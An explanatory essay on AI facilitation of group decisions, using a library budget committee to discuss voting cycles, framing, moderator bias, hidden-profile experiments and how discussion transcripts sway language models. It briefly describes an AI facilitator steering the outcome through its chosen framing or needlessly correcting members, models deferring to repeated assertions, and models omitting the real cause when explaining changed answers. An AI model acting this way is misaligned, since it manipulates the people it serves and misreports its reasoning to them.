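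With an odd number of members and single-peaked preferences, cycles can't occur. The favourite of the median member, who has as many people on one side as on the other, beats or ties with every other option. If the group's rule is to choose that favourite, nobody can gain by voting insincerely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that some strategic voting is otherwise unavoidable, doesn't apply here because it covers rules that must work for every possible set of rankings.

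With three options, the group's preferences are single-peaked if there is an option that nobody ranks last, because that option can go in the middle of the line. In the library committee, three members rank the levy last, two rank closing a branch last and two rank shorter hours last, so no line fits everyone.

Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, argued that deliberation can promote the conditions under which voting gives meaningful results. Single-peakedness is one of these. The proposed mechanism has three steps:

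1. Members who have to give each other reasons settle on a common dimension for the issue.
2. They agree on where each option lies along it.
3. Each member picks a favourite position and ranks the other options by their distance from it.

For instance, people discussing energy might come to see their choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. They can still disagree about which to build, but they agree on what they are disagreeing about. Supporters of the idea call this a *meta-agreement*.

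*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested the claim with data from nine Deliberative Polls. For each poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing papers. The participants then spend a weekend in small moderated groups, question competing experts, and answer the same survey again. The nine polls covered 13 issues on which participants had ranked at least three options.

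To measure how close a group comes to single-peakedness, List and colleagues look for the line of options that fits the most people. If it fits m out of n people, the score is

S = m / n.

The best lines for the library committee fit five of the seven members, so S is 5/7, or about 0.71. That sounds high, but seven people with strict rankings of three options can't score any lower. In the polls, S changed as follows:

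| Issues | Number of issues | Average change in S |
|---|---|---|
| Little public attention before the poll: electricity policies in Texas, sharing tax revenue around New Haven | 7 | +0.141 |
| Moderate attention: the goals of electricity policy in Texas | 3 | +0.116 |
| A lot of attention: Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport | 3 | −0.006 |
| All issues | 13 | +0.101 |

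The average rise was 0.147 among participants who knew more at the end and 0.052 among the others. Agreement on first choices fell slightly on average, so people weren't simply converging on one answer. In an experiment within the New Haven poll, half of the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first. Most or all of the rise on tax revenue came around the time when each half discussed it, so the discussions themselves probably caused the rise.

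This is decent evidence that talking can give people's preferences more structure, at least on issues they haven't argued about for years. It is weaker evidence that deliberation resolves cycles. Both before and after the discussions, each of the 13 issues had an option that no other could beat, so there was no cycle at the top to resolve. The polls had between 132 and 343 participants, and a committee of seven with entrenched views may behave more like the public did on the monarchy than on Texan electricity.

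The polls also suggest where a shared dimension may come from. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on sharing tax revenue in New Haven, where the organisers had worded the options as steps on a scale from full local control, through voluntary agreements and incentives, to compulsory sharing. List and colleagues count this as a natural ordering that deliberation helped people to see, but the organisers' wording had already made it easy to see.

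### Whoever names the dimension can pick the winner

The library committee's options have no single natural order. Suppose the AI opens the discussion by saying that the members disagree about how much the worst-hit branch should lose. That branch would lose everything if it closed (A), some of its hours if every branch shortened theirs (B), and nothing under a levy (C). This framing puts the options in the order A, B, C and makes shorter hours the compromise.

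Five members' rankings already fit this line. The other two rank the options C, A, B, which doesn't fit because it puts the middle option last. If the discussion leads them to switch to C, B, A, shorter hours would beat closing a branch 4–3 and the levy 5–2.

The AI could just as truthfully have said that the members disagree about how many library users should lose service. Shorter hours reduce service for the users of every branch, a closure for those of one branch, and a levy for none, so closing a branch is now in the middle. The two members who don't fit this order rank the options B, C, A. If they switch to B, A, C, closing a branch beats each of the other options 5–2.

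The levy can even be the compromise, because it is the middle option when the three are ranked by how hard they are to reverse. A closed branch is hard to reopen, removing a levy takes a council vote, and the libraries can restore their hours within weeks.

| Dimension that the AI names | Order of the options | Members who would have to change | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the worst-hit branch loses | A, B, C | Two, from C, A, B to C, B, A | Shorter hours |
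| How many library users lose service | B, A, C | Two, from B, C, A to B, A, C | Closing a branch |
| How hard the decision is to undo | A, C, B | Three, from A, B, C to A, C, B | Levy |

All three descriptions are accurate, and under each one, the members who change their rankings only reorder their second and third choices, which they may hardly have thought about. Any of these discussions could feel like a success to the committee, because the cycle is gone and a majority supports a compromise.

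The polls are consistent with this worry but can't confirm it. On eight of the 13 issues, the line that fitted the most people changed during deliberation. The option that beat all others changed on six of those eight issues, but on only two of the other five. Thirteen cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, and new information could have changed both the line and the winning option.

Members don't have to accept the dimension that the AI names. Two of them prefer a levy but would rather close one branch than shorten hours everywhere, perhaps because they think a library open three afternoons a week is no use to anybody. That view is sensible, but the AI's dimension, the size of the worst-hit branch's loss, doesn't capture it. Under the third step of the proposed mechanism, however, someone who has accepted the dimension and still ranks the middle option last counts as irrational.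 An AI that took the theory too literally might spend the meeting correcting these two members even though they have made no mistake.

In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue more broadly against relying on a shared dimension, because choosing one is already a value judgement. If a committee agrees to discuss "productivity", hardly anyone will defend the least productive option. Members who prefer that option must appeal to another value, such as fairness. For everyone's rankings to fit on one line, the members must accept that these two values are opposites and agree on what each option would do. Ottonelli and Porello conclude that a meta-agreement may demand more than ordinary agreement on the answer, and that it leaves little room for people with different values.

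In the library committee's case, the AI might describe the dispute as a choice between protecting the worst-hit branch and keeping service for as many users as possible. That description would be misleading, even though it sounds balanced, because the levy does best on both goals, so they aren't opposites. It would also leave out members who oppose a levy because residents can't afford it.

S rose in most of the polls without getting close to 1, but groups may not need complete agreement on a dimension. List points out that weaker patterns also prevent cycles. One of them, described by the economist Amartya Sen, requires only that every set of three options include one that nobody ranks first of the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Deliberation could therefore still help without producing complete agreement. This doesn't justify having an AI announce the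 dimension at the start, because the members then skip the discussion that would have shown them what they disagree about.

### Can a facilitator be neutral?

Organisers usually respond to such worries by asking the facilitator to be neutral. The best direct evidence on what happens when facilitators aren't neutral comes from *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013). In 2007, Spada and Vreeland let 107 students on a politics course at Yale University choose some of their own course requirements. The students voted on whether to write three short papers or one short and one long paper, and then on two exam formats. The results were binding, and the students didn't know they were part of a study.

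Before each vote, the students discussed the choice for 15 minutes in groups of four to six, with a graduate student as moderator. Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned some moderators to stay neutral and others to favour one option. The moderators who took sides read out three short statements and could otherwise only nod or shake their heads. Several of them complained that the script left them unable to influence anyone.

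When the moderator was neutral, 17% of students voted for the long paper. When the moderator argued for it, about 20 percentage points more did. Moderators who argued for the short papers, which most students already wanted, raised support for them by 14 points, but this estimate is much less certain. In the second discussion, moderators who favoured the unpopular cumulative exam reduced support for the alternative by about 20 points.

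The scripts relied on framing, with each moderator using the measure of effort that made their option look easier. Moderators who favoured short papers talked about how many hours a long paper takes to write. Those who favoured the long paper said that coming up with ideas was the hardest part, and that three papers need three ideas. Both points were fair, and the professor had already given all the students the information behind them.

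Because the moderators also said which option was probably best, the experiment can't separate the effect of the framing from that of the recommendation. An AI that names a dimension without recommending anything might have less influence. But these moderators spoke three times from a script, whereas an AI facilitator may write every summary the committee reads. Spada and Vreeland also cite a laboratory experiment in which moderators who seemed more expert were more persuasive, which is a concern if members believe the AI knows the budget better than they do.

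Evidence from other studies is mixed. A 2006 study by Macartan Humphreys and colleagues of a national forum on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe found that differences between discussion leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in what groups concluded. A later study found no robust difference in participants' views between groups with active and passive moderators, but those moderators didn't express opinions. The risk of swaying a group may come more from what a facilitator favours than from how actively they moderate.

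Procedural rules can also favour a side, even when few people would call them unfair. Some of the Yale groups had a strict rule that everyone must get a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice. In the first discussion, this rule raised the vote for the less popular option by about 17 points, whatever the moderator said. It had no clear effect in the second discussion.

Spada and Vreeland suggest warning participants that moderators can influence them, checking moderators' preferences beforehand, assigning moderators at random, and pairing moderators who hold opposing views. An AI can do versions of some of this with little effort, by shuffling the order of the options for each member and using separate sessions to draft the question from each camp's point of view. But pairing two copies of the same model is a weaker safeguard than pairing two people, because both copies may share a bias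 that doesn't show in either draft.

Some mediators have given up neutrality as an ideal and aim for *multipartiality*, which means taking each party's side in turn and putting its case as strongly as that party would. The family therapist Ivan Boszormenyi-Nagy called a similar idea multidirected partiality. An AI that framed questions this way would describe the dispute as supporters of a closure see it, then as supporters of shorter hours do, and then as supporters of a levy do, rather than look for one description that favours nobody.

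The AI may put one side's case better than another's. Members can check this more easily than neutrality, because each side knows whether the AI has stated that side's case well. The AI may also create false balance by making a weak argument seem as strong as a good one. To limit this, each version should favor its side only on values. If the figures show that closing a branch saves less than its supporters claim, the AI should say so in every version.

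### Who should word the question

The committee's written terms of reference are the best place to start. Suppose the council has asked the committee "to recommend how to close the gap in next year's library budget". That wording allows all three options, and the council wrote it before the members took sides. A council can also bias the terms, for example by asking for "savings" to avoid a levy. But members can read the terms and publicly ask the council to change them, which is harder to do when someone rewords a question during a meeting. A more serious limitation is that terms of reference rarely include criteria for comparing the options.

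The chair has some claim to word the question, because putting questions to the meeting is part of the job. Chairs may also know things that justify a narrower question. If the council's leader has said that a levy would never pass, for example, the chair should tell the committee so that members can ask how firm the objection is. The AI should accept the chair's wording as long as it doesn't exclude anything that the terms allow. It also needs to reread the terms before redrafting the chair's question. Models readily go along with what a user's wording presupposes, so an AI that only tidies up the sentence may well keep the chair's assumption.

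If the committee voted first on the question and then on the answer, the first vote would reproduce the cycle among these seven members, even though this procedure seems more democratic. Everyone can see that leaving out the levy means closing a branch, leaving out the closure means shorter hours, and leaving out shorter hours means a levy, so the members will vote for the question that leads to the answer they want. Leaving out the levy beats leaving out the closure 5–2, leaving out the closure beats leaving out shorter hours 5–2, and leaving out shorter hours beats leaving out the levy 4–3. The committee would then need to decide in what order to vote on the questions, and that vote would run into the same problem.

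The committee can stop this regress by settling the rules before anyone knows which option they will help, ideally when it adopts the AI's mandate. It can also avoid voting on the list of options by letting any single member keep an option on it, so that no majority can remove one by choosing the question. A member could then add clumsy proposals like D to confuse matters, but the committee can limit the damage by having everyone rank all the options on one ballot and comparing every pair at once. D could then no longer win at the end of a series of votes, and the count would show that all seven members prefer B to it.

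An AI can quickly write a question that is fair to all three options, such as "How should the committee close the budget gap?", but it can't produce a neutral dimension, because there isn't one. Its bias can also reach further than a chair's. A biased chair affects one library service, but a model that habitually describes budget disputes in terms of the worst-hit group would nudge every committee that uses it in the same direction, and no single committee would see the pattern. An AI is therefore a good choice to draft the question, but it shouldn't make the final decision on it.

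The remaining option is to show several framings side by side, which fits the mediators' idea of partiality to each side. Someone still has to choose which framings to show, and long lists tire people, so the members should supply the considerations themselves and the AI can group those that overlap. A deeper objection is that several dimensions may leave the committee without the shared one that would end its cycle. But the members can still find a shared dimension of their own by talking. If they don't, the cycle accurately describes what they want, and a compromise that depended on the AI's opening sentence would have hidden it.

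### A procedure for the committee

Experienced facilitators do much of this work before a meeting begins. Beacock and Saltz (2025), in *Facilitation in the AI Era*, report on a study by Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, with 22 facilitators from six continents. The facilitators agreed that designing the process is most of the job, and said that people see a process as legitimate when the participants and those who commissioned it agree on its aims. Some deliberately keep a group from deciding too quickly. The study didn't test these views, but they support settling how the question is framed before the arguments start.

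The library committee could use the following steps:

1. **Start from the terms of reference.** The AI quotes them and asks about the goal they set. It doesn't build one of the possible means, such as a cut, into the question.
2. **Collect the options.** Each member can add options before the discussion opens. The AI keeps every option that the terms allow, gives the same kind of information about each, and shows them to each member in a random order. If it is unclear whether the terms allow an option, it stays on the list unless the chair rules it out and the ruling survives any appeal.
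3. **Collect the considerations.** Each member names what matters most to them. The AI shows how the options compare on each consideration and marks any facts that members dispute. It doesn't say what the disagreement is "really" about.
4. **Check the draft.** Every member answers one question: "Could you argue for your first choice without first objecting to this wording?" If someone says no, the AI revises the draft once. If the member is still unhappy, their own version appears underneath, and the committee moves on without a vote on the wording.
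5. **Use the voting rule in the mandate.** Members rank all the options on one ballot, and the clerk compares every pair. The mandate already contains a rule for breaking cycles. If there is a cycle, the AI tells the committee before anyone applies that rule, so that members can choose to talk for longer.
6. **Reopen the list for new options.** If someone thinks of a better option during the discussion, it goes on the list and the AI updates the comparison.

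After these steps, "Which service do we cut?" might become:

> The council has asked this committee to recommend how to close the gap in next year's library budget. Which of these should we recommend?
>
> - Raise a levy
> - Close one branch
> - Shorten hours at every branch
>
> Members have said they care about how much the worst-hit branch would lose, how many library users would lose service, how hard the decision would be to undo, and what residents would have to pay. The options rank differently on each. You can propose another option, including a combination, or add another consideration.

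The chair gives up an advantage by accepting this version. Closing a branch wins by five votes to two under the original question. Under the new one, the members' present rankings still form a cycle. Closing a branch then wins only if the rule for breaking cycles selects it, as the Schulze method would, or if the chair persuades one of the four members who prefer a levy to a closure.

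## Drawing out what each member knows

Even with a fair question and a full list of options, the library committee can go wrong if its members don't tell each other what they know. Suppose that the gap in next year's budget is $200,000. According to the council's papers, which everyone has read, closing a branch would save $260,000 next year and shorter hours would save $210,000. Three members each know one thing that isn't in the papers:

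- leaving the branch's lease early would cost $45,000
- a nursery that rents a room in the branch would go, and its $20,000 a year in rent with it
- moving the local history collection would cost $15,000

A member who knows only one of these facts will still think that closing a branch would save enough money, and more than shorter hours would. Together, the three facts reduce the saving to $180,000, which isn't enough to close the gap.

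Psychologists call a task a *hidden profile* when the best option becomes clear only if members pool facts that each holds alone. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the idea in 1985 with an experiment in which small groups of students chose between candidates for student president. Most groups picked the candidate who looked best on the facts everybody had.

### Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

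Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, and n members know it, the chance that it comes up at all is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.2, a group of seven has a 79% chance of mentioning a figure from the budget papers, but only a 20% chance of mentioning the lease penalty. The chance that all three hidden costs come up is under 1%. The formula assumes that members decide independently whether to speak, which isn't quite true, but it explains why groups neglect unshared facts even when nobody is hiding anything.

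Other factors affect the discussion once somebody has mentioned a fact. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) summarises a model that includes several of them. Groups repeat shared facts more often than unshared ones. Members also trust a shared fact more because somebody else can confirm it, whereas only one person can vouch for the lease penalty. Many groups compare preferences to see where the majority lies instead of pooling information. If four people say early on that they could live with a closure, the member who knows about the nursery may see no point in mentioning it.

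In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in a meta-analysis. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared facts, by about two standard deviations, which is a very large effect for social psychology. They were also eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Adding people doesn't seem to help much. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (2024), which cites the meta-analysis, notes that larger groups tend to talk longer and spend more of that time on shared facts, without necessarily bringing out more unshared ones.

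Sharing all the facts may not be enough either. In *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people partial information about job candidates and then had them read the record of a discussion that contained every fact. Most of those whose initial information was misleading still failed to pick the best candidate. They had judged the new facts in a way that fitted the preference they already held. A facilitator therefore has to help members share their facts and reconsider their first impressions.

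### Older remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to have members write before they talk. Everyone spends ten minutes alone listing what they know about each option, the facilitator collects the notes, and the discussion starts from them. This removes the competition for speaking time. However, it favours people who write easily, and someone who has put a position on paper may feel bound to defend it.

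It matters whether the notes contain facts or preferences. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt reported in 2010 that learning other people's preferences makes group decisions worse, because people then pay less attention to the information. Yet Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) found that groups made better decisions when their members started out with different preferences, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensely. The two findings are compatible if disagreement helps by making people look harder at the facts and announcing preferences early stops them from doing so. A group should therefore exchange facts first and preferences afterwards.

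The *nominal group technique*, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, builds silent writing into a whole meeting:

1. Members write down their ideas or facts without talking.
2. Each member in turn reads out one item, and the facilitator lists it where everyone can see. The round continues until nobody has anything new.
3. The group goes through the list to clarify items, not to argue about them.
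4. Members rank or rate the items privately, and the facilitator adds up the results.

The lease penalty would almost certainly make the list in the second step, because the member who knows about it gets a turn even if the conversation has moved on. But the method takes an hour or two for a single question, and its rigid format leaves members little room to follow up an argument.

The *Delphi method*, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, keeps members apart. A coordinator sends everyone a questionnaire asking, for example, how much closing a branch would save. The coordinator then returns an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and members revise their estimates. This continues until the answers stop changing much, usually after a few rounds. Nobody can defer to the chair, because nobody knows which answer is the chair's. But the process can take weeks,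 people drop out, and members can't question each other directly. It can also lose information that only one member has. If the summary gives only the range of estimates, the member who knows about the lease looks like an outlier and may move towards the middle.

The Decision Lab's *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies*, a consultancy's guide, recommends lightweight versions of both methods for leadership teams. An AI could reduce the work further by collecting seven notes at once and merging the duplicates within a minute. Whoever merges the notes always has some influence over the result, and that influence would pass to the AI. The committee would lose information again if the AI condensed the lease penalty, the lost rent and the moving costs into "some additional costs".

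### Testing an AI facilitator on 281 groups

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) ran the largest experiment on whether an AI can draw out unshared facts, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*. They recruited 1,475 people and formed 281 groups of five decision-makers. They preregistered the study, recording their main measure and analysis before collecting the data.

Each group had ten minutes of text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, and each member saw about half of the 30. A positive fact counted as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1, which gave these scores:

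| Facts taken into account | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Those that any one member saw | 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

Eldoron was clearly the best city, but all five members had reason to start out preferring Myloria.

Alsobay and colleagues randomly assigned the groups to four conditions. Some groups had no help. Some saw a single message at the start encouraging them to share everything they knew. Others had a sixth participant, who was not a trained professional, as facilitator. In the last condition, OpenAI's GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and replied when someone addressed it. The human and AI facilitators had none of the facts, and their jobs were the same: to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep a scoreboard of pros and cons.

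Groups with GPT-4o brought up 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Neither the human facilitators nor the opening message made a statistically significant difference. The AI's advantage may come from its persistence. It addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. For instance, it would point out that the group hadn't heard from Red yet. The most active members shared no more than they would have without the AI, so the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have added nothing.

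The groups didn't make better decisions, however:

| Share of groups | No help | Opening message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| The facts mentioned favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

The differences in the second row could be due to chance. With 70 groups in each of the two conditions, the gap between 23% and 31% is consistent with GPT-4o lowering the success rate by as much as about 23 percentage points or raising it by as much as 6, so a large benefit is unlikely.

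The last row shows where the groups went wrong. In 63% of the groups with GPT-4o, a simple count of the facts that members had mentioned would have favoured Eldoron, yet only 23% of the groups chose it. Groups also seem to have given more weight to facts about Myloria. In the choice between the two cities, a point in Myloria's score was associated 86% more strongly with the decision than a point in Eldoron's. This fits what Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt saw in individuals who had read every fact. The extra facts also seem to have helped little by themselves, since the count favoured Eldoron almost as often in groups without help.

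The count gives every fact equal weight. A group could reasonably care more about transport than about friendly residents, so not every choice of Myloria was a mistake. But groups that start with full information usually do much better on tasks like this, so different values probably don't explain most of the gap.

Members rated GPT-4o above the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but found it more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators' messages. Some members were glad to be reminded to speak, while one felt "singled out" by the reminder.

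The experiment used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A current model would probably write shorter messages and keep a better scoreboard. It is less clear whether it would lead to better decisions, because the members already had enough facts in front of them and didn't use them.

### What newer experiments add

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (November 2026) got a more encouraging result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They had 138 groups of three choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Some groups had no AI facilitator, some shared one, and in others each member had a private one. The facilitator was GPT-5, which is newer than GPT-4o but also no longer current. After each new message, it rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or argue against an emerging consensus, and it spoke only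 if one of these scores was above 70 out of 100.

Groups agreed unanimously on the best candidate in 32.6% of cases without a facilitator and 56.5% with either kind of AI. The AI didn't have the candidates' ratings, but its summaries listed the ones members had mentioned for each candidate and counted how many were "exceptional", "good" or "average".

Several differences from the Microsoft experiment could explain the better result. Córdova and colleagues told members that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, so anyone who read an accurate summary could see who was ahead. In the city task, members had to decide how much each fact mattered. The three members of each hiring group also started with information that favoured three different candidates, so one of them leaned towards the best candidate from the start. Finally, GPT-5 decided when to speak instead of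 speaking on a timer.

Some of the gain may also reflect agreement more than insight, with a dissenting member joining two who were already right. A group counted as successful only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and members earned a bonus for doing so. Groups with an AI had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously for a candidate, whether or not they chose the best one.

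The experiment also can't show which of the AI's three activities helped. *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making* (Hsu, 2026), a master's thesis from Taiwan, comes closer to separating their effects. Groups of three people did a hidden-profile task with an AI that asked for information, pulled it together, did both, or stayed out of the discussion.

The groups with the silent AI made the most accurate decisions. When the AI only asked questions, members disclosed more unshared facts, but their mental load increased and they made worse decisions. When it only summarized, members found it helpful but didn't share enough information for the summaries to improve the outcome. Doing both worked better than the separate effects would suggest, because the summaries offset some of the burden of the questions. This is only one thesis, and its result conflicts with that of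 Córdova and colleagues on whether a group is better off with an AI at all. Both results are consistent with the idea that an AI that asks members for more facts should also help them keep track of the answers.

### Asking, tabulating or recommending

An AI that only asks questions leaves the most to the members, since it neither adds facts nor weighs them. It can work without understanding library finance. Its questions can still influence the result. If it asks three times about the drawbacks of a closure and never asks about shorter hours, it will collect more facts against the closure, all of them true. Asking every member the same questions about every option fixes this. The larger problem is that members are left with a longer list of facts and no help in using it, which was the weak point in Hsu's groups.

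Tabulating means listing each fact once, next to the option it affects. This is useful because repetition misleads people. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes how groups fail to allow for hearing the same shared arguments repeatedly. In a table, the lease penalty and the saving in the budget papers each take up one row, even if five people have cited the saving and hardly anyone has mentioned the penalty.

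For the library committee, the part of the table about money might look like this:

| | Closing a branch | Shorter hours |
|---|---|---|
| Saving according to the budget papers | $260,000 | $210,000 |
| Penalty for leaving the lease, once | −$45,000 | none |
| Lost rent from the nursery, every year | −$20,000 | none |
| Moving the local history collection, once | −$15,000 | none |
| Saving next year | $180,000 | $210,000 |
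| Saving in each later year | $240,000 | $210,000 |

The AI can safely add up these rows, because they are all in dollars and the committee's terms of reference concern a budget, but it shouldn't count them. A count would put three points against the closure, or four if the AI listed the legal fees for the lease separately. Counting worked for Córdova and colleagues because the experimenters had defined the best candidate by a count. Nobody has defined the best library service that way, so a tally of pros and cons would give the committee a decision rule it never chose.

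Even the savings figures depend on which period the AI chooses. Shorter hours save more next year, but closing the branch saves more over three years, at $660,000 compared with $630,000. An AI that showed only one of these periods would steer the committee, even if its arithmetic were accurate. The terms of reference mention next year's budget, so the table should include next year's savings, but members should see the later years too.

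An AI's recommendations help a group most when the AI has all the relevant facts. In a study by Zercher and colleagues, 81 teams chose a pilot for an airline. Teams whose AI member had all the facts decided more accurately than teams without an AI. When the AI had only some of the facts, as each person did, teams did no better than those without an AI, and they trusted the AI less.

In a real committee, the AI is in the second position. At the start it has the council's papers, which favour the closure because it saves money, but it doesn't know about the three hidden costs. An early recommendation would add the AI's authority to the mistake the committee needs to avoid. Later it may know as much as anyone, but the remaining dispute is partly about whether residents should pay more to keep their libraries open. That question has no correct answer, and neither did the task in *Real-Time Group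 Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), where groups divided a donation budget between charities.

The AI helps the committee more by making statements that follow from the table under a stated condition, such as "If the measure has to close next year's gap by itself, closing a branch falls $20,000 short." Members can check that statement and also reject its condition, perhaps because they would cover the shortfall with a small levy. Members can check much less in a statement like "The committee should shorten hours." If they vote to ask for a recommendation, as their mandate allows, they should first write down their own views, and the AI should explain which values its recommendation depends on.

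Asking first and then tabulating is probably the best default, although the evidence for it is mixed. In the Microsoft experiment, GPT-4o had instructions to do both, and the groups that had it chose no better than the others.

### The AI's opening questions

Before the library committee starts talking, the AI could send all seven members the same questions and give them ten minutes to answer in writing:

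> 1. Which parts of the library service do you know best? This could be a building, the staff, the accounts or a group of readers.
> 2. What do you know for and against each of the three options that isn't in the budget papers? Please include small or uncertain points.
> 3. How do you know each point, and who could check it?
> 4. What have you heard from people who would lose a service or pay the levy?
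> 5. Which of your answers may the committee see, and may it see your name next to them?

Everyone gets the same request at the same time, so nobody has to feel singled out. The AI learns from the first question whom to ask when information is missing. In the hiring experiment, the shared AI knew which criteria each member had information about, so it could direct its reminders to the right members. The second question asks for points on both sides so that members don't report only what supports their favourite. None of the questions asks for a first choice, because members should see each other's facts before they count supporters.

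The AI then posts the table, and members check that it has recorded their facts correctly. Before the general discussion, it asks everyone, "Which fact here was new to you, and does it change how you compare the options?" This is meant to address the failure in the Microsoft experiment, where groups had the facts but didn't use them, though no study has tested this question. If the chair still prefers to close a branch after reading that it would save only $180,000 next year, the chair may have other reasons, such as the larger savings in later years, and the other six members can ask about them.

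## Preventing extra weight for the chair and the most talkative member

After the library committee has checked its table of facts, the members start arguing, and some will say much more than others. Suppose they write 2,000 words in a group chat, and the chair writes 900 of them. The other six members average about 183 words each, and the one who knows about the lease penalty writes 40. If the committee then asks its AI for a summary, 45% of what the AI reads will come from the chair, who is one of the seven members (14%).

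### Why people follow whoever talks most

Groups give talkative members extra weight even without an AI. According to the *babble hypothesis*, how much people say determines whether others see them as leaders, and the quality of what they say matters little. The World Economic Forum's *People who speak more are more likely to be considered leaders* (2021) describes a test with 33 groups of four to ten university students. Each group had ten minutes to plan a military or business simulation and an hour to play it, and every student nominated between one and five people as leaders. *Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues, 2020), which reports the same study, found that speaking time predicted the nominations even after accounting for intelligence, personality and gender.

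LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) summarises a more recent experiment with a similar result. In it, 198 students in 38 teams climbed a simulated Mount Everest over Zoom. The researchers assigned roles at random and gave each role information that the team needed and nobody else had, so everyone had a similar reason to speak. Students who spoke more still ranked higher as leaders. Michael Johnson, one of the researchers, notes that speaking time is associated with measures of intelligence but may be a better indicator of dominance.

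Both studies measured who looked like a leader, which isn't quite the same as whose proposal won. The usual reference on decisions themselves is Suzanne Weisband's 1992 study, which compared groups that met face to face with groups that used computers. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, cite it for the point that a group's decision often depends less on who has the best information than on who speaks first. They add that even a junior member can anchor a discussion this way. In most committees, though, the chair opens the meeting and so speaks first.

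Leaders also influence which facts stay in the discussion. Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz (1998), in *Leadership style and the discussion of shared and unshared information*, compared participative leaders, who draw others in, with directive ones, who push the discussion along themselves. Groups with participative leaders discussed more information, including more of the facts that only one member knew. A leader can also signal that a fact matters by repeatedly returning to it. The library chair may unintentionally crowd out the lease penalty by repeatedly mentioning the savings from a closure.

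The decision rule can change who speaks. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, formed groups of five, varied the number of women, and told each group to decide either by majority or unanimously. In most groups, women spoke for less than 75% as long as men. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously, and when groups with many women decided by majority. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant (2014), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that interruptions were part of the reason. In majority-rule groups with few women, the interruptions women faced were negative on balance, and both the women themselves and others then saw the women as less influential.

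If the library committee had to decide unanimously, it would probably deadlock, because its members' rankings form a cycle. The experiment also suggests that the best rule depends on who is in the group. The committee could instead require unanimous approval of the AI's record of what each member said. That may do little to balance speaking time, but it would give the quietest member a veto over how the record describes their view.

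### How a transcript can sway a model

An AI that summarises the discussion could pass this imbalance on or make it worse. Most research on how that might happen involves single prompts to one model, or AI agents talking to each other, and many of the models are small or a few generations old. The results below therefore show what kinds of text can sway a model, but a committee can't use them to estimate how much extra weight its own chair would get.

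Talkative people repeat themselves, so the first thing to examine is how repetition affects a model. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open models questions from seven datasets. After each answer, they inserted six lines all asserting the same wrong answer, then asked again. They changed only who seemed to be speaking, and counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

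| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to read the question carefully | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer with no speaker at all | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from named people in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

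Most of the effect on the models' answers remains when there are no peers, although earlier work had treated such changes of mind as conformity to peers. The models seem to take a plain assertion as evidence. This can help, since they corrected 63.1% of their mistakes when the inserted lines asserted the correct answer without a speaker. But hiding who said something may not stop the statement from swaying the AI. It might even increase the statement's influence, because "Person 1" persuaded the models less often than no label did, although this difference varied between models.

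Hu and Qu also tested the number of assertions separately from the number of speakers, using two of the models. A single line with no speaker overturned 91.6% of correct answers, six identical lines overturned 74.7%, and six differently named speakers overturned 62.7%. So repeating a claim didn't make it more persuasive, perhaps because six identical lines look odd. For a committee, it matters more that one repeated claim had at least as much effect as six separate people. An AI that reads "closing a branch saves more" six times in the chair's messages could easily write that the committee broadly accepts it.

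Asking the AI whether the chair had influenced it wouldn't help much. When the models explained their changed answers, they usually gave reasons about the question and left out the inserted lines. Choosing a larger model may not solve the problem either. Hu and Qu tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, and the larger ones were swayed more often.

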